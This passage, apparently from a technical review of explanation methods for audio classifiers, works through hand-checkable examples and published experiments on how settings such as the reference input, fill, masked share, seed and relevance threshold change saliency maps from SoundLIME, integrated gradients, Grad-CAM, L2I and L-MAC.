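The L-MAC and LMAC-TD decoders both have settings for the classifier layers they draw on, the loss weights, the training recordings and the network's random starting values. L-MAC also has settings for the strength of fine-tuning and its similarity threshold, and LMAC-TD has one for the mixing weight.

### Access, output and settings side by side

| Method | Access needed | Output | Main settings |
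|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | One value per input cell or sample | Logit or probability; treatment of sign |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | One value per input cell or sample | Noise level; number of noisy copies; seed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | One value per input cell or sample | Reference input; number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps of one layer | Coarse grid, stretched to the input's size | Layer |
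| LRP | All weights and activations | One signed value per input cell or sample | Rule for each kind of layer; starting relevance |
| Sliding occlusion | Scores only | One value per patch, averaged where patches overlap | Patch size; stride; fill |
| SoundLIME | Scores only | One signed weight per selected segment, frequency or block | Segmentation; number of copies; kernel; number of segments kept; seed |
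| audioLIME | Scores only, plus a source separation program | One signed weight per source and time span, playable | Separation program; time spans; number of copies; penalty; seed |
| Kernel SHAP | Scores only | One signed weight per segment | Segmentation; fill; number of copies; seed |
| Random forest | Scores only | One non-negative value per segment | Segment length; fill; share and run length of masking; number of copies; trees; seed |
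| L2I | Internal signals and scores, plus training data | Relevance per spectral pattern, playable | Number of patterns; loss weights; layers; relevance threshold |
| L-MAC | Internal signals and gradients, plus training data | Mask over the STFT, playable with the original phase | Loss weights; layers; fine-tuning strength; similarity threshold |
| LMAC-TD | Internal signals and gradients, plus training data | Waveform | Mixing weight; loss weights; layers |

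## Calculations that show why a setting can change the map

The four invented examples in this section show how a setting can change a map, and each is small enough to check by hand. Maps also change in experiments on real classifiers. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) changed the fill in SoundLIME and got different top segments for the same decisions of a singing detector. But nobody knows exactly what a real classifier used, so it is hard to tell why the map changed. In the invented examples the classifier is a short formula, so every difference between maps has a known cause.

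### The reference input of integrated gradients

Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the energies in two frequency bands, measured in decibels:

$$f(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 + b$$

The gradient for each band is 0.1 at every point between the reference input and the recording, so integrated gradients reduces to

$$a_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

with $w_i = 0.1$. The recording has −20 dB in one band and −60 dB in the other. Three references give three maps:

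| Reference in both bands | Importance of the −20 dB band | Importance of the −60 dB band | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| −40 dB | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| −80 dB | 6 | 2 | 8 |

With a reference of 0 dB, both bands have negative importance, and the quiet band's value is three times the loud band's. With a reference of −80 dB, both values are positive, and the loud band's is three times the quiet band's. The band with the larger magnitude changes when the reference passes −40 dB, halfway between the two bands' energies.

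These maps are all correct. The values in each row add up, as they should, to the recording's score minus the reference's score. The recording scores 8 points lower than a sound at 0 dB in both bands, mostly because its second band is much quieter. It scores 8 points higher than near-silence, mostly because of its first band. Someone who wants to know which sound raised the score probably wants the comparison with near-silence, but software that uses an array of zeros as the reference will compare the recording with the 0 dB sound.

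In a decibel spectrogram, 0 dB means an energy equal to a fixed reference level set by the software, so an array of zeros does not represent silence. If the reference is the energy of the loudest cell in the spectrogram, the array represents a sound as loud as that cell at every frequency and moment. Silence would be minus infinity on this scale, so programs usually cut the scale off at a floor such as −80 dB.

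The same problem affects fills. Mishra and colleagues point out that zero is a suitable fill for an image with pixel values from 0 to 255, where it is the lowest intensity. In a log-mel spectrogram with negative values, however, they note that filling with zero may make quiet regions louder. Replacing a cell of −60 dB with 0 dB multiplies its energy by a million.

### The share of the sound that a mask removes

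Suppose a clip contains two barks and the jingle of a dog's collar. The score is 1 if at least one bark is audible and 0 otherwise, plus 0.3 if the jingle is audible. An explainer removes each of the three sounds independently with probability $p$, the share of sound masked, and fits a linear surrogate model to the scores of the masked copies.

When removals are independent and there are many copies, the weight of a sound is the average score of the copies that keep it minus the average score of the copies that remove it. For the collar, the difference is always 0.3. Copies that keep the first bark get 1 from the barks. Copies that remove it get 1 only if they keep the second bark, which happens with probability $1-p$. So

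$$w_{\text{bark}} = 1-(1-p) = p, \qquad w_{\text{collar}} = 0.3$$

Raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises each bark's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and moves the collar from first to last in the ranking. Pooling equal numbers of copies at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, roughly as Bolaños and colleagues did, would give nearly equal weights of 0.31 for each bark and 0.30 for the collar.

The barks' weight depends on $p$ because either bark alone is enough to keep the score up. Removing one lowers the score only if the other is also missing, which happens in a share $p$ of the copies. A linear surrogate can't represent this interaction, so it averages the effect of removing a bark over the masks used to fit it.

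Occluding one sound at a time is the extreme case. Removing either bark leaves the score at 1.3, and removing the collar lowers it to 1.0, so the map gives both barks zero and the collar 0.3. Shapley values instead average what each sound adds to the score over every order in which the sounds could be restored. The first bark restored adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each bark comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

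Removing sound in runs can reverse the ranking even when $p$ stays the same. Suppose the barks are so close together that a mask that removes one also removes the other half of the time. If $q$ is the probability that a mask removes both, the weight becomes

$$w_{\text{bark}} = \frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-p)+q-p^2}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$, this is 0.36, so the barks rank above the collar. If the removals are independent, $q = p^2$ and the formula gives $p$ again.

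The surrogate's kernel can have the same effect. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the usual form of LIME for images, in which each segment has an even chance of being kept and a copy with $d$ segments removed gets the weight $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$. If the width $\sigma$ is very large, all copies count equally and each bark gets 0.5. If it is very small, only copies with at most one segment removed count, and each bark gets zero, as with occlusion. As the width decreases between these extremes, the collar overtakes the barks.

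Random forests can represent sounds that substitute for each other, and Bolaños and colleagues suggest that this is why forests did best in their tests. But the importances still depend on $p$. A sound's importance in a forest is the variation in the score that it explains. The barks together explain $p^2(1-p^2)$ and the collar explains $0.09\,p(1-p)$. Even a forest that fitted this classifier perfectly would rank the collar above each bark when $p$ is below about 0.16.

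### Sampling noise

Because the masks are random, two runs with identical settings but different seeds give somewhat different maps. Of $N$ masked copies, about $Np$ remove a given sound and $N(1-p)$ keep it. The weight of the sound is roughly the difference between two averages. If the scores scatter around the surrogate's predictions with a standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the weight is about

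$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{Np}+\frac{s^2}{N(1-p)}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $p = 0.2$, the error is 0.1 for 100 copies and 0.03 for 1,000. The gap between the collar and a bark at $p = 0.2$ is also 0.1. If other sounds in the clip produce this much scatter, the first bark will rank above the collar in about one in four runs with 100 copies and about one in 80 runs with 1,000.

The explainer needs many more copies when two weights are close. To separate weights that differ by 0.01, with a margin of two standard errors, it would need about 80,000. This makes it less surprising that Mishra and colleagues needed at least 50,000 copies before SoundLIME's top three segments stopped changing, even though the excerpts had only ten segments. With a fixed fill, however, the classifier could score each of the 1,024 possible masks once, and a weighted fit to the complete set would have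 no sampling error.

The formula assumes far more copies than segments. On a clip with 100 segments, a linear surrogate has 101 unknowns, so 100 copies can't determine the weights without a penalty. Masking very little sound also makes the estimate noisier. If $s$ stays the same, lowering $p$ from 0.2 to 0.05 nearly doubles the error, because fewer copies then remove any given segment.

### Random error and a changed question

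Using more copies makes maps from different seeds agree, but maps made with $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.4$ still differ. Even with a million copies, the first bark's weight is close to 0.2 in one case and 0.4 in the other. Each weight is the average effect of removing the first bark when the other bark is missing with probability $p$, so changing $p$ changes the quantity being estimated. The classifier's formula doesn't make either value the "true" importance of the bark.

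The seed and the number of masked or noisy copies affect only random error. The reference input, the fill, the segment length, the masked share, the length of the masked runs and the kernel change what the map measures. So do the layer in Grad-CAM and the noise level in SmoothGrad. Too few steps in integrated gradients cause an error that is the same on every run but, like random error, shrinks with more computation. A noise fill changes what the map measures, because it replaces silence with a different kind of sound, and it also adds random error, because the classifier's output varies from one draw to the next.

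A user can separate the effect of the setting from noise by running every setting with several seeds. If maps from two seeds at $p = 0.2$ differ as much as a map at 0.2 differs from one at 0.4, the comparison is mostly noise, and using more copies is the right response. If the two groups of maps still differ as $N$ grows, the user has to decide which question to ask. Averaging the groups doesn't help much, because the average of 0.2 and 0.4 gives each bark the same saliency as the collar, which neither setting does.

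### A band that contains only hum

A map can also be accurate about the classifier and still mislead people about the sound. Suppose mains hum runs through a collection of recordings, whether or not they contain a dog. One band contains the energy $s$ of any bark plus some hum energy $h$, and another contains only hum:

$$x_1 = s + h, \qquad x_2 = h, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The hum band carries no information about dogs, since the hum is equally strong whether or not a dog is present. The classifier still needs this band, because subtracting it cancels the hum in the other band. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

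For a recording with $s = 3$ and $h = 2$, integrated gradients with a zero-energy reference gives 5 to the bark band and −2 to the hum band. Occluding the hum band with zeros raises the score from 3 to 5, so occlusion also gives it −2. A reader who sees only absolute values might wrongly conclude that hum is a sign of a dog, and one who sees the minus sign might wrongly conclude that hum is evidence against a dog.

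Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) gave this example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat in place of the hum, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their second, more extreme example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and another, which contains no information about the label, has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

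In the hum example, the second band's weight depends on how strongly that band picks up the hum. If it contains only a quarter of the hum energy, $x_2 = 0.25h$, the classifier needs a weight of −4 to cancel the hum. A plain gradient map would then show the hum band as four times as important as the bark band. Integrated gradients would still give the hum band −2, because the larger weight multiplies a smaller energy, so whether the hum band ranks first depends on the explainer.

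*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) separates two meanings of "important" that readers of maps tend to confuse. An input can influence the model's decision, or it can be statistically related to what the model is trying to predict. The hum band is important only in the first sense. The paper's example is a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, and a clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly infer that it is a risk factor.

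They also tested how often explainers make this mistake, using small synthetic images instead of sounds. Each image had 8 by 8 pixels, with a class signal on the left and a distractor that covered two corners, one of which it shared with the signal. Even when the linear classifiers were almost perfect, maps from LIME, SHAP and two variants of LRP, averaged over many images, gave importance to the corner that contained only the distractor. LIME's median score for telling signal pixels from the rest stayed at about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that used the correlations in the training data scored close to 1.

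A follow-up replaces the experiment with algebra. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, take two inputs with correlated noise, of which only the first contains the signal, and derive what each explainer gives for the best possible classifier. That classifier has the weights

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

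where $c$ is the correlation of the noise, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations in the two inputs, and $\alpha$ scales the weights to length one. With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the signal. Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give it importance. So does integrated gradients, although the printed formula for it contains squared inputs that do not follow from the definition. For a linear score the value is $w_2(x_2 - x'_2)$, which is zero only if the input happens to equal the reference.

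A removal test does not detect the problem. Wilming and colleagues calculate how much the squared error rises when the test removes one input. With the same numbers, removing the signal raises the error by about 1.02, and removing the suppressor raises it by 0.25. The second increase counts in favor of a map that highlights the suppressor. Bolaños and colleagues cite this as a reason to distrust the faithfulness score FF.

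Whether a map should highlight the hum band depends on what the map is for. The classifier uses that band, so a map that highlights it is faithful. An engineer would want to know this, because if someone filters the hum out of that band alone, a recording with no dog and a hum energy of 2 will score 2 instead of 0. But someone looking for signs of a disease wants inputs that are related to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods which highlight suppressors can't be used straightforwardly to check a model against expert knowledge, and can't answer causal questions.

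For the second purpose, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output over many recordings. In the hum example, the output is $s$. The hum band doesn't vary with $s$, so its covariance is zero, and the bark band's covariance is the variance of $s$. This "activation pattern" describes both the data and the classifier, and for a linear model it is the same for every recording.

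Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to non-linear models and single decisions with a method called PatternLocal. It starts from the weights of a local surrogate, computes the surrogate's output for training examples similar to the one being explained, and measures how each input varies with that output. In tests on synthetic images and brain scans with artificial lesions, it reduced the importance given to suppressors. The method needs input units that mean the same thing in every example. Frequency bands do, but the 37th segment of one clip generally has nothing in common with the 37th segment of another, so PatternLocal is hard to apply to maps of time. None of these studies measures how often trained audio classifiers rely on suppressors.

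### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions and some widely used explainers, there are no right settings for a user to find. Their theorems cover explainers that are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its values add up to the difference between the recording's score and the score of the reference or, for SHAP, the average score over a set of references. It is linear if the map for the sum of two scores is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

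The theorems also assume that the models are moderately rich, which roughly means that the score can bend between the reference and the recording. Neural networks easily meet this condition. An example with a single frequency band shows why it matters. Suppose the reference is −80 dB, the recording is at −20 dB, and two classifiers both score 0.1 at the reference and 0.7 at the recording. Classifier A's score rises over the whole range and would keep rising if the band were louder. Classifier B's score peaks at −30 dB and is already falling at −20 dB.

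Completeness requires the band's importance to be 0.6 for both classifiers. Suppose someone uses the map to predict whether making the band slightly louder would raise the score. It would for A but not for B. Because the map is the same for both, any fixed rule for reading it gives the same answer for both, and so is right about one classifier and wrong about the other. A rule that guesses "yes" some of the time also averages 50% accuracy across the two, so for this prediction the map is no better than random guessing. Moving the reference to −60 dB would change the importance value, but the same problem would arise for another pair of classifiers that agree at the new end points.

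The setting does not change the map for a linear classifier, because two points determine the classifier's slope. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.7 over 60 dB, the slope is 0.01 per decibel throughout.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three uses of attribution: describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features, and finding what a person could change to get a different decision. Someone looking for spurious features in a fake-speech detector might check whether the length of the opening silence affects the score. If the score is the same at the reference length and the actual length, silence can get an importance of zero even though the score varies widely at lengths in between.

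Plain gradients are an exception because they are not complete. The gradient at −20 dB is positive for A and negative for B, so it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, but it does not explain how the score got from 0.1 to 0.7. Grad-CAM and learned masks are not complete either, so the theorems do not apply to them, but this is not evidence that their maps are right.

The theorems prove that a pair like A and B must exist somewhere among the possible networks, but they don't show how common such pairs are, and a particular trained classifier may be well behaved between the reference and the recording. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the proofs rely on complicated functions with many bends, and shows that attribution already fails for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes assigning importance to groups of features. This works for the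 clip with two barks and a collar. An explainer that always keeps or removes both barks together gives them a joint weight of 1 and the collar 0.3, whatever share of the sound it masks, but it has to know, or learn, that the barks belong together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) claims more broadly that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, but it is a recent preprint by independent researchers and needs checking.

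Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether a detector relies on up to 300 milliseconds of opening silence, a user could trim the silence in steps of 10 milliseconds and compare the 31 scores. Becker and colleagues similarly shifted the frequencies of male and female voices to test a guess that came from their maps. The number of queries grows with the number of things that can change at once, and one example in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper takes 20,000. The paper's experiments use tables and images, so it is unknown how much computation the approach would save or add for audio. The answers also depend on how the recordings are altered, since a trimmed or filtered clip can be as unlike the classifier's training data as a masked one.

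## Experiments that vary one setting and compare the maps

Researchers can measure how much a saliency map depends on the explainer's settings by keeping the classifier and the recording fixed, changing one setting, and comparing the new map with the old one. This can show that two reasonable settings give conflicting explanations of the same decision, so that a reader who sees only one of them will be too confident in it. The comparison can't show which map is more faithful, and a real classifier has no short formula to check the maps against.

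The result depends partly on how one measures similarity. Spearman's rank correlation orders the segments of each map by importance and compares their positions:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of segments and $d_i$ is the difference between segment $i$'s ranks in the two maps. The value is 1 if both maps rank the segments in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Structural similarity (SSIM), a measure from image processing, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and is 1 for identical maps. The simplest measure is overlap, the number of segments that appear among the top few in both maps.

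Suppose a map gives five segments the values 0.50, 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. If a new setting swaps the third and fifth values, the rank correlation between the two maps is 0.6, although the two important segments are unchanged. If it swaps the first and third values instead, the rank correlation is also 0.6, but the most important segment drops to third place. Only the second swap would change what a reader concludes. Counting the segments shared by the two maps' top twos distinguishes these cases (two shared segments against one), but it ignores the size of the values. When the second and third segments are almost tied, a tiny change in either value can change which of them is in the top two.

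Overlap also needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Two lists of three segments, each picked at random from the same ten, share no segments 29% of the time, at least two 18% of the time, and all three 0.8% of the time.

### The 2020 sweep on image classifiers

Bansal and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first systematic study of this kind, on photographs. They picked 1,735 images that four networks all classified correctly. Two of the networks were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were "robust" versions, trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels. The seven explainers were the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, sliding occlusion, LIME, and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest blur that makes the class score collapse. For each setting they tested, they compared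 a reference map with maps made at other values. The average SSIM was as follows:

| Setting varied | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion, patches of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
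| Occlusion, patches of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

LIME's maps for the standard networks changed a lot when only the seed changed. LIME looked much more stable by a measure that compares the edges in two maps, so a study that reported only this measure would have missed most of the instability. The researchers had divided each image into 50 superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar pixels. They suspect that the outlines of the superpixels, which stay the same from run to run, supply most of the edges.

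One occlusion experiment illustrated the effect of patch size with a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave a blank map, because hiding a small piece of the ball barely changed the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the user doesn't know in advance. Occlusion on a spectrogram presumably has the same problem with a long siren and a short click.

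The robust networks gave more stable maps under SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation, but not consistently under occlusion when the patch sizes differed widely. So stability depends partly on the classifier, and a number of noisy copies that is enough for one network may be too small for another. The robust ResNet-50 was also less accurate, classifying 56% of the standard test images correctly, against 76% for the ordinary one.

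The team also scored every map for accuracy and found that averages over a dataset hid the instability. One score, the localisation error, measures how poorly a map locates the main object. For LIME on ResNet-50, the average error was 0.30, but the error for a single image varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.16. If these variations are independent from image to image, the average over 1,735 images has a standard deviation of only about 0.004. A table of average scores would therefore look almost the same for every seed, even though the map for a single image could be good with one seed and bad with another.

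This also affects how to read their comparison of settings, which measured how much the average Insertion score moved when each setting was changed. (Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, starting with those ranked highest by the map, and tracks how fast the class score rises.) Changing the number of superpixels in LIME moved the average 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. In Meaningful Perturbation, the number of optimisation steps had 74 times the effect of the seed, and the blur radius 16.6 times. The ratio of 130.5 doesn't mean that the number of superpixels changes a single map 130 times as much as the seed does. A new seed makes some maps better and others worse, so its effects largely cancel out in the average, whereas changing the number of superpixels can shift the scores of most images in the same direction.

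### How many masked copies SoundLIME needs

Research on audio has concentrated on SoundLIME and singing detectors. In the 2017 paper that introduced SoundLIME, Mishra and colleagues tested how the number of masked copies affects its explanations. They ran it five times on each of 80 excerpts, using the neural singing detector and the 24 blocks described earlier, and counted how many different blocks appeared in the top three across the five runs. The count can range from 3, if every run picks the same blocks, to 15, if no two runs share a block. They repeated this with five random batches of excerpts and with between 100 and 10,000 masked copies.

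In Mishra's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Machine Listening* (2020), the top five blocks became stable at about 5,000 copies, with a count of roughly 6, and the top three at about 10,000, with a count of roughly 4. An explanation with 10,000 copies took around five minutes on a computer with a 1.6 GHz processor. Because the time grew in proportion to the number of copies, 1,000 copies would have taken about half a minute. Both the paper and the thesis call 1,000 copies a good trade-off, although explanations still change from run to run at that setting.

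This matters for the 2017 paper's best-known result, that SoundLIME revealed an untrustworthy classifier. Two simpler singing detectors, a decision tree and a random forest, both labelled two clips correctly. Singing filled four of the ten segments in each clip. Four of the six segments that SoundLIME highlighted for the decision tree contained no singing, compared with one of six for the random forest. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the tree was probably responding to the instruments. They may well be right, but they used 1,000 copies and reported one list of segments per clip, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain with another seed.

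In a later test, Mishra and colleagues used a retrained neural detector and 400 excerpts, with ten time segments instead of 24 blocks and up to 70,000 copies. They needed at least 50,000 copies for stable explanations, and another 500 excerpts, from a collection of mostly Japanese pop songs, gave the same result. Even with that many copies, the top-three lists from five runs contained a median of four different segments, whereas identical lists would contain three. Ten segments allow only 1,024 possible masks, so 50,000 copies leave little sampling error. A likely reason for the extra segment is that the third and fourth segments were often almost tied. If so, the lists exaggerate the instability, and publishing the weights along with the top three would let readers see the ties.

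### What to put in place of the removed sound

In the same 2020 study, Mishra and colleagues asked whether SoundLIME's explanations depend on the fill. They compared five:

- zeros
- the lowest value in the whole dataset
- the lowest value in the excerpt
- the average value in the excerpt
- Gaussian noise, normalised separately for each frequency band

The first three were meant to imitate near-silence, and the average and the noise to be sound without any useful structure. The researchers divided each excerpt into ten segments, numbered 0 to 9, by time or by frequency. They used 70,000 masked copies and listed the three segments with the largest weights, positive or negative. They began with eight excerpts, four with singing and four without. These are the lists for the four with singing:

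| Segments | Singing probability | Zeros | Dataset minimum | Excerpt minimum | Excerpt average | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.915 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 7, 2 | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 7, 8 | 1, 8, 2 |
| Frequency | 0.861 | 2, 4, 8 | 6, 2, 3 | 7, 2, 6 | 2, 6, 9 | 7, 6, 1 |
| Time | 0.871 | 5, 1, 8 | 2, 5, 3 | 5, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 0 | 6, 7, 9 |
| Frequency | 0.966 | 1, 7, 8 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 6 | 1, 7, 8 | 5, 7, 1 |

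In the top row, the explanation selects segments 1, 4 and 3 when the fill is zeros, and segments 5, 7 and 8 when it is the excerpt average. A user who tried only one of these fills would not know that the other gives a different answer. In seven of the eight excerpts, no segment was selected under all five fills.

Random error could also cause such differences, so the team ran SoundLIME five times with each fill on 72 other excerpts. They dropped the dataset minimum because it usually gave unstable lists, even with 70,000 copies. The other fills were about as stable as zeros, so for those four, the disagreement in the table comes mainly from the fill, not the seed.

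They then compared zeros with the three remaining alternatives on 1,800 excerpts. The excerpt average gave the lists most similar to those from zeros, and the excerpt minimum and noise gave less similar ones. The lists from noise fairly often shared no segment with those from zeros, which would happen about three times in ten if the lists were unrelated.

Zeros and the average may have given similar results because the two fills were nearly the same. The detector's inputs are normalised log-mel spectrograms, so if the program inserted the zeros after normalisation, each zero stood for roughly the average energy of its band in the training data. In that case, the excerpt minimum, rather than zeros, would have been the test of near-silence.

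To choose among the fills, Mishra and colleagues built excerpts in which they knew where the singing was. They used 50 songs with separate vocal and instrumental tracks, and replaced three of the ten segments in an instrumental excerpt with the vocals from the same moments. This produced 2,000 excerpts, of which they kept the 656 that the detector labelled as singing. They preferred the fill whose top three positive segments best matched the three vocal ones:

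| Fill | All three segments match | At least two match |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt average | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zeros | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Excerpt minimum | 7.2% | 62.7% |

All four fills did far better than chance. The average produced the most complete matches, but on the looser criterion it was about equal to zeros and noise. The researchers attribute the average's advantage to the detector reacting more strongly to the other fills, so that inserting them isn't equivalent to removing a segment. That fits the poor result for the excerpt minimum, because a detector trained on complete songs has rarely processed a sudden 160-millisecond gap in the music. The researchers recommend the average only for maps of time, and didn't run this test on maps of frequency.

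The criterion also assumes that a correct map must highlight all the singing, but this detector only has to detect singing in the central frame of the excerpt, and it uses the rest as context. It could ignore a vocal segment at the edge, and a faithful map would then leave that segment out and score lower. The middle of an excerpt had about a three in ten chance of containing vocals, and the detector labelled 33% of the excerpts as singing, as one would expect if it relied mostly on the middle. The winning fill may therefore give the most plausible maps, but not necessarily the most faithful ones. The excerpts were also unlike the training songs, in which singers usually have accompaniment, and Mishra and colleagues accept that this probably lowered the match rates.

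The best fill may be different for another classifier. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) points out that SpecAugment, a common training technique, sets random strips of the spectrogram to zero. A classifier trained this way has learned to handle zero-filled gaps, whereas the singing detector was trained with pitch shifts, time stretching and random filters. Bolaños and colleagues have since compared zeros with noise on several other kinds of audio classifier.

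### A threshold that improves one score and worsens another

Listen to Interpret (L2I) has a relevance threshold that decides which spectral patterns the explanation includes. When Paissan and colleagues compared L2I with their own method, L-MAC, on environmental sounds mixed with noise, they ran it at four thresholds. They report average scores instead of comparing individual maps:

| Threshold | FF (higher is better) | AD (lower is better) | Same label from the kept part (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is simpler) |
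|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 12.78 | 0.15 | 5.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 11.72 | 0.11 | 4.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 7.90 | 0.06 | 2.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 3.21 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The best threshold for L2I depends on the metric. It is 0.2 under FF, which measures how much the class score falls when the highlighted part is removed, and 0.8 under AD, which measures the percentage of the score lost when only the highlighted part is kept. Someone who wanted to make L2I look good could pick either threshold and report the metric that favors it.

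The fall in FF matches the trend that Parekh and colleagues found, since the test removes less sound at a higher threshold. The improvement in AD is strange, because the classifier should lose more confidence when less sound is left. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier gave the kept part its original label in only 2% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with an average confidence loss of 3%.

Paissan and colleagues don't explain this, and remark only that L2I returns "less active interpretations" at higher thresholds. Many explanations may have been empty. L2I divides every pattern's contribution by the largest one in absolute value. If that largest contribution is negative, it may be that no pattern exceeds 0.8, and L2I then keeps nothing. If the scoring program recorded a zero for each empty explanation, every average would shrink towards zero, whether low or high values are better. All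 seven scores in the paper do shrink towards zero. This is a guess, and checking it would require the number of empty explanations at each threshold.

L-MAC, with an FF of 0.20 and an AD of 1.15, scored better than L2I did at any of the four thresholds, so the choice of threshold doesn't change the main comparison. L-MAC's fine-tuning strength had a smaller effect. Raising it from 4 to 32 lowered FF from 0.21 to 0.18 and raised AD from 1.98 to 4.42, so here both scores were better at the lower setting. The image sweep showed that average scores like these can stay nearly constant while individual maps change.

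### Settings that audio research has hardly varied

The experiments on SoundLIME and L2I vary the number of copies, the fill and a threshold. None of them holds everything else fixed while varying the segment length, the layer used by Grad-CAM, the background used by SHAP (the values that stand in for removed parts), or the frame length of the spectrogram. Sweeps of these settings on audio classifiers seem to be rare. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* also describes perturbation methods as comparatively little studied in audio. For the input representation, the closest experiment is the comparison of STFT and mel masks by Paissan and colleagues, which again reports average scores and not the similarity of maps.

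*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from time series in general. It varied the background, how the series was perturbed and how it was divided into segments, for several classifiers and datasets. In most cases the quality scores hardly changed, but a few combinations of classifier and dataset showed large differences between settings. Elaborate ways of choosing segment boundaries rarely beat equal lengths by enough to justify the extra work, which is reassuring for audio explainers that cut a clip into equal pieces. The result is little help in choosing how long those pieces should be, for example when the sound is a bark. The scores are also averages over datasets, so they don't show how much single maps changed.

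Some audio papers mention instability without measuring it. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) applied several explainers to a bird song classifier and attributed LIME's tendency to mark empty regions to its random perturbations. But the comparison used one randomly chosen recording per class, and a single map doesn't show how much of it is due to the seed. The marks in empty regions may have had other causes, such as the fill or the classifier's actual use of the silence between notes.

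### Stabilised LIME, averaging and reporting the spread

Some variants of LIME adjust its settings automatically to make the maps more stable. S-LIME, which comes from outside audio research, tests statistically whether a new set of masked copies would lead to the same choice of segments, and draws more copies if the result is uncertain. OptiLIME adjusts the width of the kernel to find the most stable explanation that still fits the classifier to a required degree. Either would be better than choosing 1,000 copies because it is quick. However, S-LIME still needs many copies when two weights are nearly equal, since halving the gap between them quadruples the number needed to separate them. When OptiLIME widens the kernel, heavily masked copies count for more, which changes what the weights measure, as the calculations with two barks showed.

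Neither variant provides a way to choose the fill. In the singing experiment, four fills gave about equally stable explanations but disagreed about which segments mattered, and all four would have passed S-LIME's stability test. A linear surrogate that fits the classifier badly can also give explanations as repeatable as those from one that fits well.

Another response is to average many maps. *EVolutionary Independent DEtermiNistiC Explanation* (2025) proposes an audio explainer, EVIDENCE, that combines thousands of partial spectrograms, each keeping 30% of the original, into what the paper calls a "definitive" result. Using thousands of copies should reduce random error, but the 30% is still a setting that can change the map. Averaging over several percentages would still require choosing which ones to include and how to weight them.

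Averaging can also make maps look more trustworthy than they are. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the maps for the standard ResNet-50 became more similar to the plain gradient maps for the robust version, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to about 1.4. They warn that a user could wrongly conclude that the two networks reason alike. The warning is fair, but the result doesn't prove that smoothing introduced an error, because nobody knows how similar the two sets of maps ought to be. Both networks had classified the same photographs correctly and may have relied on some of the same evidence, which the noise in the plain gradients had obscured.

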